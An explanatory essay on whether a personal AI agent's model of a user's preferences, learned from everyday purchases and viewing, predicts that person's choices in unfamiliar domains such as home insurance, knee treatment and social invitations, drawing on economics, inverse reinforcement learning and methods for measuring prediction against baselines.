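# Whether a model of a user's preferences transfers across domains of delegated action

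## What a user model is and what it means for one to transfer

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person across their accounts and applications. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, describes agents that use a person's preferences, schedules and earlier instructions to handle email, travel, shopping and personal finance. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026 and says more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created one in the first month and a half, according to NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026). Meta says shopping is the most common use, but the same agent may also read its user's inbox, spending and calendar.

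An agent with extensive access to a user's records builds a model of what that user likes. Most of those records come from frequent, low-stakes decisions, but some of the decisions people might delegate are rare and high-stakes. A model built from everyday choices transfers if it also predicts what the same person would want in matters such as health, money or friendship.

Suppose that Ruth, who is 54, has let an agent read two years of her purchases, her calendar and her film choices. The records show that she pays extra for refundable tickets, buys the same few brands, keeps most weeknights free and watches crime dramas and documentaries. In one week the agent faces three new tasks. Her home insurance is up for renewal, and the agent must choose between a $500 deductible with a higher premium and a $2,000 deductible with a lower one. The deductible is the part of a claim that she pays herself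 before the insurer pays anything. She has also torn cartilage in her knee, and the agent must propose either surgery or physiotherapy for her to raise with her doctor. Finally, a friend has invited her on a weekend away with eight people, two of whom she knows, and the agent must reply. She made no decision quite like these in the two years on record.

Each task is a delegated action, in which the agent acts on Ruth's behalf and makes the choice it predicts she would want. The treatment proposal is a mild case, since Ruth and her doctor still decide. Each task also falls in a different domain, a class of decisions with similar kinds of options, stakes and norms. In research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, the source domain provides the data for the user model, and the target domain is where the system must predict. *Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Zhu,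 Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual motive for linking the two, which is that the source has plenty of data and the target has little. For Ruth's insurance, surgery and weekend, the agent has no target data at all.

### What an agent stores about a person

A user model is whatever an agent stores or computes about one person in order to predict that person's choices and judgments. A remembered fact becomes part of the user model only when the system uses it in a decision, a distinction Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also make in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the idea as a formula in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*. An agent without personalization picks an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*, *h*), where *s* is the state of the task and *h* is the agent's internal state, such as the notes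 it has accumulated so far. A personalized agent picks with probability π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* represents this user's preferences, so two people can give the same instruction and get different results.

The representation *p* can take several forms, and the form limits what an agent can compute in a new domain. A film service may store a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that people with similar ratings get similar lists. The numbers have no names and no meaning outside films. To choose an insurance deductible for Ruth from her film vector, a developer would need data on other people's film ratings and insurance choices, with both recorded for each person, and would have to learn a mapping between the two. Zhu and colleagues list such mappings among the field's main difficulties.

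Economists more often work with the weights of a choice model. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) starts from random utility theory, in which an option's value to a person is *U* = *V* + ε. *V* is the systematic part, which an analyst can build from the option's attributes, and ε covers noise and whatever the analyst does not observe. The user model is then the set of weights Ruth gives the attributes. If her purchases imply that she will pay $4 to get a parcel one day sooner, that figure is the ratio of her weight on a day's delay to her weight on a dollar. Insurance also has prices, so her weight on price has a counterpart there, but her weight on delivery time does not. Neither weight applies to pain, scarring or the odds that a knee operation fails.

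A written profile has no such limits. A language model can apply "Ruth is cautious, loyal to what she knows and protective of her evenings" to any request, including all three of hers. The model will produce an answer about her knee whether or not she is cautious about her knee, and it is unclear which treatment "cautious" favours.

Other agents store separate facts about the user (window seats, no meat, a sister's birthday in May) and retrieve the few that seem relevant to a request. As Li and colleagues note, the agent can therefore have different information in different domains. This makes transfer harder to judge. If the agent makes a poor proposal about Ruth's knee, her records may not predict her medical judgment, or the system may have failed to retrieve the record that does.

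Xu and colleagues also sort preferences by content. They describe tone, reasoning style and personality traits as often stable across tasks, and interests and likes as more dependent on context. This division is plausible, but it does not measure how far either kind transfers.

### Same strength, same rank, better prediction

A preference can "transfer" in at least three senses. The first is that a person holds it equally strongly in both domains, so Ruth would pay as much to remove a given financial risk to her house as to her car. The second is that people rank in the same order in both domains, so if Ruth is more cautious than most drivers, she is also more cautious than most homeowners. The third is only that an agent that knows her behaviour in the source domain predicts her choices in the target domain better than a baseline does. A baseline is a prediction made without the user model,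 such as the deductible that most policyholders choose, or most policyholders of Ruth's age and income.

The strength of a person's preference can change between domains while their rank among other people stays the same. In an invented example, Ruth would pay $60 a year to be rid of a risk to her car that costs $40 on average, and two neighbours would pay $50 and $45. For a risk to the house with the same average cost, the three would pay $90, $75 and $65. Everyone would pay more for the house, but Ruth still ranks first. An agent that applied her $60 to the house would buy too little cover. If it used her rank instead, and knew how people in general insure their homes, it would estimate what she would pay about right.

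Real households show a similar pattern. *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) compared deductible choices in car and home insurance and rejected the hypothesis that a household is equally risk averse in both. Many households appeared more risk averse when insuring their homes. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) then tested whether households keep their ranking by risk aversion, using deductible choices in three kinds of property insurance and limit choices in two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking held across contexts with stakes of the same magnitude, but not when the stakes were very different. So when stakes are similar, households' ranking by risk aversion can be stable even if the strength of their aversion changes.

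The finding that the claim about strength fails depends on modelling assumptions. To estimate a household's aversion to risk, the 2011 study had to assume that households know their true odds of filing a claim and maximize expected utility. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues argue that any test of complete consistency also tests assumptions like these, so they compare rankings instead. They acknowledge that a stable ranking "does not preclude a rank preserving difference" in how much risk people will bear from one domain to another.

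Einav and colleagues also supply an example of the claim about prediction. When employees at Alcoa, an aluminium producer, chose their benefits, a person's other insurance choices had about four times as much predictive power for a given insurance choice as a rich set of demographics. The comparison with demographics matters because a stable ranking of people across domains need not improve predictions beyond a good baseline. If older people both watched more documentaries and chose lower deductibles, and nothing else connected the two, documentary viewers would rank as more cautious in insurance, but an agent that already knew Ruth's age would learn nothing about her deductible from her films. One choice can also help predict another without the two expressing a common preference. A run of purchases for a new baby might predict that someone wants more health cover, even though the two may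 reflect different preferences.

Transfer is the improvement in predicting a person's target-domain judgments that comes from knowing their source-domain behaviour. In negative transfer, the source-domain information makes the prediction worse. Zhu and colleagues expect this problem to grow when a system links many domains, especially if some of them have little data. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper, covers a feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos and other records. It describes what seems to be an everyday example of negative transfer, which it calls "tunnel vision". A user who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops, when a generic itinerary would probably have suited them better. Venkatachary presents this as a known problem but doesn't give a figure for how often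 it occurs.

### Judgment, behaviour and what is good for the person

The agent has to predict which option Ruth would choose, or approve, if she considered the matter herself. Its records mostly contain her behaviour, which can differ from her judgment for ordinary reasons. Venkatachary mentions a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a birthday present for a brother, a book that the buyer returned the next day, and household accounts that mix several people's tastes. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, adds a parent who has hundreds of photographs from a golf course but does not care for golf and goes there for a son. A model could correctly forecast more Saturdays at the golf course and still be wrong about what the parent likes, and the mistake would surface as soon as an agent used the forecast to book a golfing holiday.

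People also endorse actions that a forecast of their behaviour would not include. NEPM describes Bob Lindsey, a retired man whose agent noticed that a store had cut the price of shirts he had just bought. At the agent's suggestion, he asked for the difference and got $54.11 back. He was delighted, and said he "never would have thought of it". Agents can also advise a user to skip the morning latte to stay within a weekly budget for treats. Past purchases predict that the user will buy the latte, but the budget is better evidence of what the user wants on reflection.

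Xu and colleagues call statements such as a budget or "I don't eat meat" explicit preferences. They find these statements informative but sparse, so developers fall back on implicit preferences inferred from behaviour. Reusens and colleagues point out that a language model never observes a user's true preferences, only proxies for them: prompts, past behaviour, and demographic details. An evaluation that scores an agent against the user's next click also relies on a proxy, so it counts correctly predicting a purchase the user regrets as a success.

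What is good for Ruth can differ from what she would choose. Suppose the operation offers the better chance of a full recovery, but Ruth dreads anaesthesia and would refuse it even knowing the odds. An accurate user model predicts the refusal. An agent that proposed the operation because it helps most patients might be giving sound advice, but it would have failed to predict her choice. Reusens and colleagues observe that users expect agents to act in their best interest, a phrase that covers both doing what the user would choose and doing what would benefit the user. Evidence on transfer concerns only what the user would choose.

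### Where one domain ends and another begins

All the definitions so far use the word "domain", but researchers disagree on how to divide decisions into domains. Zhu and colleagues call the concept "still very confusing", noting that some studies treat films and books as two domains, while others treat textbooks and novels as separate domains. *Multi-Domain Collaborative Filtering* (2012) used the five most popular genres in a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people as separate domains. *Dynamic Intention-Aware Recommendation System* (2017) cites a scheme in which domains can also differ by the type of feedback or the period in which people gave their ratings.

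Whether a user model transfers depends on how domains are defined. If Ruth's ratings of crime dramas predict her ratings of documentaries, that counts as transfer when each genre is a domain, but as ordinary prediction when film is a single domain. If domains are divided by period, predicting this year's film ratings from last year's also counts as transfer. The same issue arises in the Alcoa study, in which Einav and colleagues examined employees' five insurance choices and one choice about how to invest a workplace retirement account. Their data show substantial transfer if each kind of cover is its own domain. If insurance is a single domain, the only evidence of transfer in the same data is the link between insurance and retirement investing, which they found was statistically significant but much weaker.

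Companies also draw boundaries, for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published in January, described a separate space for health with its own memories. Context from a user's other chats could enter this space, but health information could not leave it. The space offered help with comparing insurance plans, so Ruth's health insurance deductible would have belonged there with the information about her knee, and the deductible on her house with everything else. By July, OpenAI had loosened the separation, and ChatGPT can now use connected health information in any conversation if the user permits it. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the health space, often during another task such as planning a meal. Rules of this kind determine which records an agent may read,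 but they are not evidence about which records predict a user's preferences.

It makes more sense to divide domains by options, stakes and norms than by product name. The 2018 insurance study found that rankings did not hold where the size of the stakes changed, even though every choice was about insurance. On this view, Ruth's three tasks differ in how closely they resemble the choices in her records. The deductible involves prices, as her shopping does, but adds uncertainty and a larger possible loss. The invitation involves what she owes a friend, and her calendar may hold some evidence of that. The treatment has different options and stakes, and also involves a doctor. Experiments on recommendation seldom cover such different domains. *A novel approach for venue recommendation using cross-domain techniques* (2018) reports that few combine more than two or three domains, and that these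 are usually films, music and books.

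## The argument for transfer and the premises it needs

Ruth's agent has no record of her choosing a treatment or a deductible, so any forecast it makes from her shopping and films depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Ruth has a definite judgment in the target domain, or would form one if she considered the matter.
2. Her choices in the source domain reveal a disposition of hers, such as caution, and not just the prices she faced, her income, her habits or her beliefs.
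3. The same disposition governs her judgments in the target domain.
4. The agent knows how that disposition shows itself there.

Economists have long argued this way. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes their standard practice, revealed preference analysis, as inferring how people decide from their choices and then predicting what they will do in other settings. Many AI researchers work on the same assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds it most clearly in inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for computing a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the field has largely adopted the assumption without considering alternatives.

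### Whether there is a judgment to predict

People often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, and the way of asking affects the answer. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the experiments behind this view, including one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Of the players who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose, but when they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little. A user model fitted to these players'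 choices would have predicted the wrong prices, even though the bets were the same.

Slovic claims that people construct some preferences on the spot, when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. An agent most needs transfer for these decisions, because people make them too rarely to leave much of a record. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people use whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a well-known medical case in which people look more favourably on a treatment when they hear the share of patients who survive than when they hear the share who die, although the odds are identical. If Ruth would accept surgery under one description and refuse it under the other, it is hard to say which answer her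 agent should have predicted.

One reply is that experience removes the inconsistency. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated these reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Experience may make Ruth more consistent about home insurance, which she renews every year, but she will probably decide about this knee only once. A better reply is that her judgment is definite enough if she would give the same answer after her doctor had described the options fairly in more than one way, even if some trick of wording could change it. If she dreads anaesthesia, she may well refuse the operation under any description. But if her answer would still change from one fair description to another, the correct forecast is that she has no settled preference, and a forecast of either treatment is wrong.

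Ruth might also fully understand both treatments and still prefer neither. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better for the person and yet they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose that Ruth prefers neither surgery nor physiotherapy, and then learns that the physiotherapist has a clinic on her street. She would now prefer physiotherapy if she had considered the two treatments exactly equal, so if she is still torn, they were not equal. Purchase records cannot show this, because they contain only what a person chose, and people sometimes pick arbitrarily between options they cannot rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem with the data that developers use to train AI systems, since the people who supply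 it must always state a preference. The problem lies partly in the usual models, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list alternatives that leave some pairs of options unranked, such as utilities that take a range of values instead of a single number, but an agent would still need evidence of which pairs those are.

Some judgments, however, are very definite. Psychologists call things that people refuse to trade for anything else protected values. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the question was framed, while people with few such values showed robust framing effects. So the evidence on constructed preferences does not apply equally to everyone or to every question.

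But protected values are hard to transfer. In the choice models that economists use, a person's weights fix a rate of exchange, such as the $4 Ruth would pay to get a delivery a day sooner. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, explain that for a protected value this rate is infinite, since no amount of money compensates for the loss. Suppose Ruth would never break a promise to a friend for money. Her shopping could not reveal this, because everything in a shop has a price. A developer could not express it by giving "friendship" a large weight either, since a large enough saving would outweigh any finite weight.

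Baron and Leshner doubt that protected values are as absolute as people claim. They asked people about harms such as the extinction of a species or the employment of a ten-year-old in a garment factory, then varied the number of cases and the probability of harm. Even people who had called a harm unacceptable at any level of risk accepted the action more than half the time when it carried a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a single case. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held". If they are right, an agent could in principle learn the rate at which a user would trade a protected value for other things, but only from questions about that value, not from the user's grocery choices.

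### What a choice reveals

Daniel, another invented user, always buys the cheapest brand of everything, including pasta, batteries and detergent. His agent must predict whether he would want a branded medicine or its cheaper generic, and which of Ruth's two home insurance deductibles he would choose. His record is consistent, but at least four explanations fit it, and they lead to different predictions.

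| Why Daniel buys the cheapest brand | Medicine | Home insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Thrift: he hates parting with money | The generic, even if he thinks the brand slightly better | The $2,000 deductible, for its lower premium |
| Low income | The generic while money is short, perhaps the brand if an insurer pays | Unclear: he needs the lower premium but could not find $2,000 after a claim |
| Indifference: he does not care what his pasta is like | No prediction, since he may care a great deal about side effects | No prediction |
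| Belief that all brands are equally good | The generic if he believes the same of drugs, the brand if a pharmacist persuades him otherwise | The cheapest insurer for a given policy, but no prediction about the deductible |

More of the same data will not separate these explanations. Let w_p be the weight Daniel puts on a dollar, w_q his weight on quality in groceries, and D the difference in quality that he believes exists between two jars of sauce. If the better-known jar costs $1 more, he buys the cheap one whenever

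w_q × D < w_p × 1.

Thrift and low income both make w_p large, indifference to quality makes w_q small, and a belief that brands are equal makes D small. From each purchase, the agent can infer only that the inequality holds. If price gaps vary from $1 to $5 and Daniel buys the cheaper jar every time, the agent learns that the extra quality is worth less than $1 to him, but it cannot tell which of the three quantities is responsible. Habit would produce the same record if Daniel compared prices once, years ago, and has bought the same jar ever since.

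Manski shows how serious the confusion can be with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, K, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Experimenters often find that proposers offer half, and have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer. They have one of two aims: to maximize their own expected payoff, or to maximize the expected product of the two players' payoffs, which is a way of caring equally about both. They also hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. He works out the best offer for each type:

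| Proposer's aim | Small offers have a fair chance | Acceptance is certain only at half or more | Acceptance is certain only if the responder gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | K/4 | K/2 | K/2 |
| Both players' payoffs | K/2 | K/2 | 2K/3 |

Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are entirely selfish. If the responder could no longer refuse, a proposer who wanted to maximize the product of the payoffs would still offer half, but a selfish one would offer nothing. Two proposers who made the same offer in the source domain would therefore make different offers in the target domain.

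Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have proved general results of this kind. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) illustrates the idea with a robot that learns to bake a cake by watching an expert in one kitchen. Two reward functions might lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen, but may lead to different behaviour in another kitchen with new options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if a method cannot distinguish between reward functions with the same average over what might happen next, the reward it learns is essentially unconstrained in a new environment where actions have different enough consequences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for many models of behaviour, a reward learnt from someone who discounts the future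 at one rate comes with no guarantee at another rate, even one that is almost the same. These theorems rule out guarantees, but they do not show that a typical prediction will be bad.

The best way to address this is to find cases where the explanations predict different choices. In principle, as Manski recounts, an economist could learn one person's preferences by watching that person choose under many different prices and incomes. He calls this more a thought experiment than a practical proposal, because researchers rarely have such data about one person. A personal agent comes closer to having it. If Daniel gets a raise and starts buying better coffee, low income was probably the reason he hadn't before. If he orders the most expensive dish when his employer pays, he is not indifferent to quality, at least in food. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse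 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports this approach formally by showing that a reward function cannot be identified from behavior in one environment, but can be identified up to a constant from behavior in two sufficiently different ones. The two environments may be the same person's circumstances at different times.

An agent can also ask users what they believe. Manski's remedy is to measure people's beliefs directly, as probabilities, and combine them with the record of their choices. Asking Daniel whether he thinks branded drugs work better would distinguish between two rows of the table. His choices are still useful, because people describe their own preferences poorly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing prompts, and that as few as two choices matched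 the predictive value of a prompt.

An agent can also predict a user's choices without the disposition that the premise requires. Daniel's low income is not a disposition, but it limits what he can spend at both the pharmacy and the insurer, so knowing it can improve predictions in both places. That improvement counts as transfer only if the baseline did not already include his income, and relying on his income will mislead the agent when his circumstances change or somebody else is paying.

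### Whether one disposition governs both domains

Suppose the agent overcomes these difficulties and learns exactly what Ruth likes in films. Whether this says anything about her knee depends on a further assumption, which a little algebra makes clear. Let A be films and B medical treatment, let x_A and x_B be what she gets in each, and let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters that describe her preferences there. Her utility is additively separable if it is a sum with one term for each domain:

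U = u(x_A; θ_A) + v(x_B; θ_B).

When Ruth chooses between two films, *a* and *a′*, nothing changes in her medical care. She picks *a* if

u(a; θ_A) + v(x_B; θ_B) > u(a′; θ_A) + v(x_B; θ_B).

The term v(x_B; θ_B) appears on both sides and cancels. Ruth would choose the same film whatever the value of θ_B, so her film choices alone cannot provide evidence about θ_B, however many the agent observes. If both domains share a budget, her spending on A may provide some evidence about θ_B, because it depends on how much she wants to keep for B, but her choice between two films at the same price still provides none.

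Anything the agent infers about θ_B must therefore come from a link between the parameters that holds across people in general. If people with a certain θ_A tend to have a certain θ_B, knowing Ruth's θ_A helps the agent estimate her θ_B. If the two are independent across the population, the agent's best estimate of her θ_B after seeing all her films is still the population average, which is the baseline.

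A simple way to write the link is a shared-component model, in which each person's parameter in domain *d* is

θ_d = λ_d·g + s_d.

Here *g* is the domain-general component, the part of a disposition that shows up in a person's choices in every domain. The loading λ_d is the same for everyone and measures how strongly *g* affects choices in domain *d*. The specific part s_d belongs to one person in one domain. If *g* is caution, Ruth may have a high *g* and also a specific fear of anaesthesia that has nothing to do with how she shops. To keep the arithmetic simple, measure every parameter from its population average, give *g* a variance of 1, and suppose that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. The covariance between two domains is then

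Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = λ_A·λ_B,

and the best linear prediction of θ_B from θ_A is θ_A multiplied by λ_A·λ_B / Var(θ_A).

Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, and both parameters have a variance of 1. The multiplier is then 0.4. If Ruth is two standard deviations more cautious than average in A, the agent should expect her to be 0.8 standard deviations more cautious than average in B. It should also expect to be wrong quite often, because knowing θ_A removes only 16% of the variance in θ_B. If either loading is zero, the multiplier is zero and the agent is back at the baseline.

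Ruth cannot supply the loadings, since the agent has seen her in only one domain. They have to come from other people whose choices a researcher has observed in both. From such people the researcher can calculate Cov(θ_A, θ_B), which is the product of the two loadings and all that the prediction requires. Two domains do not reveal the loadings separately, since 0.8 and 0.5 have the same product as 0.4 and 1. With a third domain, C, the researcher can separate them, because

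λ_A² = Cov(θ_A, θ_B) × Cov(θ_A, θ_C) / Cov(θ_B, θ_C).

Mappings between domains in recommender systems also depend on data from people who are active in both domains. Without such people, the data can show how cautious people are about purchases and how cautious people are about surgery, but not whether those who are cautious about one are also cautious about the other.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a shared component, although the algebra cannot establish whether one exists or how large it is. Later sections give measurements, including those for attitudes to risk. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further end, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. They cite research in which values guide choices across domains. On this view, Ruth's craving for a particular snack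 should predict little about her choices beyond food, while the importance she places on security might affect her choices about insurance, health and friendships. A similar idea is common in robotics. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a record of someone's behaviour, because even a slight change in the environment can make that behaviour useless while the goal stays the same.

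Neither argument gives an agent much basis for predicting one person's choices in a new domain. Kanwal and Tran describe values as shaping broad patterns of choice in large groups without uniquely determining them, so two people who both care about security could make opposite decisions about surgery. Russell assumes that the goal stays the same and considers which description of it will still hold in a new setting, but in Ruth's case it is unclear whether the same goal applies.

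### How the disposition shows itself

Even a disposition that governs both domains can push choices in an unexpected direction. Caution generally leads people to buy more insurance, because they want protection from a large loss. Thrift can lead them to buy less, because the premium is a certain expense. In a shop, a cautious person and a thrifty one may both compare prices, avoid impulse purchases and keep every receipt, and a language model might reasonably summarize either as "careful with money". An agent could not determine from this phrase whether to choose a $500 or a $2,000 deductible.

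In the worst case the two cancel out. Let *c* be a person's caution and *t* their thrift, and suppose that the two are unrelated in the population. Careful shopping reflects their sum, *c* + *t*, while the amount of insurance a person wants reflects the difference, *c* − *t*. The covariance between shopping and insurance is

Cov(c + t, c − t) = Var(c) − Var(t).

If caution and thrift vary equally, the covariance between careful shopping and insurance cover is zero, so one does not predict the other even though both dispositions govern both domains. If thrift varies more than caution, the covariance is negative, and the most careful shoppers tend to want the least cover. An agent that assumed they wanted the most would then show negative transfer.

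One reply is that a developer doesn't need to know the direction in advance, because data on people in both domains shows the sign of the relationship as well as its size. A developer with data on shopping and insurance would discover that careful shoppers buy less cover. The developer could improve on this by looking for purchases that distinguish caution from thrift. Ruth pays extra for refundable tickets, for example, which suggests that she is cautious rather than thrifty. This approach works for insurance because many people buy it and companies record the purchases, but few datasets combine people's shopping with their decisions about torn cartilage.

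A cautious person might choose either treatment for the knee, depending on whether the operation or a knee that never recovers seems more dangerous. Caution could also lead to either choice about the invitation, since a weekend with near-strangers could be awkward and declining could hurt a friend. Ruth's caution is the same in each case, but its effect depends on how she interprets the situation, which a later section discusses.

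Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a weakness of preferences themselves. A preference is only an ordering of options, and without knowing why a person ranks them in that order, a developer is unlikely to predict how the person would rank new ones. They propose modelling a person as evaluating the options by several distinct standards, weighing those standards against each other where possible, and then deciding. They suggest that language models could help with the evaluation, since these models seem to capture roughly what words like "helpful" or "safe" mean in context. But they think language models alone would be poor models of people.

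Ruth's tickets show what an agent could gain from knowing her reasons. Perhaps she pays for refunds because she hates making commitments she cannot undo. That reason also applies to her knee, and it favours physiotherapy, because she can usually have the operation after trying exercises but cannot reverse it. Or perhaps her sister is often ill and Ruth has had to cancel three trips at short notice. In that case the agent can learn nothing from the tickets about which treatment she would prefer.

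## How to measure transfer between domains

A researcher can test for transfer without knowing why people make the choices they do. The test uses people whose judgments are recorded in both a source domain and a target domain. The researcher hides each person's target judgments, predicts them from that person's source behaviour, and checks the predictions against what the person said or chose. Repeating the test with a baseline that ignores the source behaviour shows how much that behaviour added. The result depends heavily on the score used, because some popular scores are high even for a model that has no information about the individual.

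### Four scores

Suppose Ruth and Tom rate, from 1 to 7, how much they want insurance against fire, burglary and lost luggage. Ruth answers 7, 4 and 1, and Tom answers 5, 4 and 3. A model with no information about either of them predicts the average answers, 6, 4 and 2, for both.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define accuracy as

1 − (mean absolute error / range of the scale).

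The range here is 6. The model misses Ruth's answers by 1, 0 and 1, an average of 2/3, so its accuracy is 1 − (2/3)/6, or 0.89. Its accuracy for Tom is the same. The correlation across questions for one person is an even more lenient measure. It is high when the model predicts high answers to the questions that the person rated highly, and here it is 1 for both neighbours, even though Ruth's views are stronger than average and Tom's are weaker.

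The correlation across people, calculated for one question at a time, gives the model no such credit. It predicts 6 for everyone on fire insurance, so it cannot tell who wants more cover. With no variation in the predictions the correlation is strictly undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. For a source score *x* and a target score *y*, the correlation is

r = Cov(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y)),

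where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variance in *y* that a straight-line prediction from *x* explains. The multiplier of 0.4 in the earlier example about Ruth's caution was a correlation, since both variances were 1.

Correlation also has a limitation, because it ignores the level of people's ratings. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second gets their order right. In one of their studies, a richer description of each person raised the correlation for a question about lack of control from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. An agent deciding how much insurance to buy needs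 the level as well as the order.

The fourth score, normalized accuracy, accounts for people answering the same question differently on different occasions. It divides a model's accuracy by the person's own test-retest consistency, which is how accurately their answers on one occasion predict their answers on another. A model can have a normalized accuracy above 90% even if it makes the same prediction for everyone. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), about a thousand Americans played five economic games for real money, then played them again two weeks later. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices on the two occasions differed by 0.21 on average, so their consistency was 0.79. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so its accuracy was 0.72 and its normalized accuracy was 0.72/0.79,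 or 91%.

### Choosing a baseline

Each of these scores needs a baseline, and a weak baseline can make almost any model look good. Across Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. The population average is harder to beat. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) re-examined an earlier evaluation of digital twins, which are language models that use extensive data about a particular person to answer as that person. The twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while the average answer of the other participants reached 92.6%. Ahn and colleagues also reviewed 52 papers that applied such simulations. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none reported how the average answer would have scored.

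A fairer way to report accuracy is as improvement over a baseline. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, Park and colleagues found that random guesses matched 35% of people's answers, the most common answer matched 59.3%, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. One of their simulations matched 72.8%. That is 92% of the rate at which people matched themselves, but it covers only two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and that rate.

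Even the correlation across people needs a baseline. Peng and colleagues gave a language model no personal information about the participants, and its answers still had an average correlation of 0.080 with theirs, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model responded to those differences.

Demographics are the baseline that matters most for an agent, which will usually know its user's age and roughly what they earn. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of two predictors with the target, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Together they explain a share of the variance equal to

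R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

In the earlier example, suppose that watching documentaries and being older each correlate 0.3 with choosing a low deductible, and that they correlate 0.8 with each other. Either one alone explains 9% of the variance in deductible choice, and both together explain 10%. A researcher who left out age would credit documentaries with 9% of the variance, but they add only one percentage point to what Ruth's agent could already explain from age.

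Accurate predictions of group averages cannot replace any of these tests, because a model can make them without predicting individuals well. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a framing experiment in which digital twins closely reproduced the average effect on people, but the correlation between individuals and their twins was close to zero. In another experiment, the twins carried the strongest signal about individuals, but their average effect was in the wrong direction.

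### Noise in the measurements

Imperfect measurement lowers a correlation even when the underlying link is strong. Write a person's observed score in each domain as a true score plus an error:

x = T_A + E_A and y = T_B + E_B.

If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with each other, they add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(x, y) = Cov(T_A, T_B). They do add to the variances. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people, Var(T)/Var(x) for the source. Dividing the covariance by the inflated standard deviations gives

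observed r = true r × √(reliability A × reliability B).

If the true correlation is 0.5 and both reliabilities are 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The source score explains 9% of the variance in the target score, although the true scores share 25% of their variance. A researcher who saw only the observed correlation might conclude that the two domains have little in common, which is why a later section covers the reliability of risk measures in detail.

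Running the formula backwards corrects for noise. Park and colleagues did this for one of their simulations, raising its correlation with people's answers on ordered scales from 0.64 to 0.74. The corrected figure estimates how closely two things are related. It does not describe how well an agent will do, since the agent has to work with the noisy records. The correction also assumes that errors are independent. If people answer both sets of questions in one sitting and some tick high numbers throughout, that shared habit will raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

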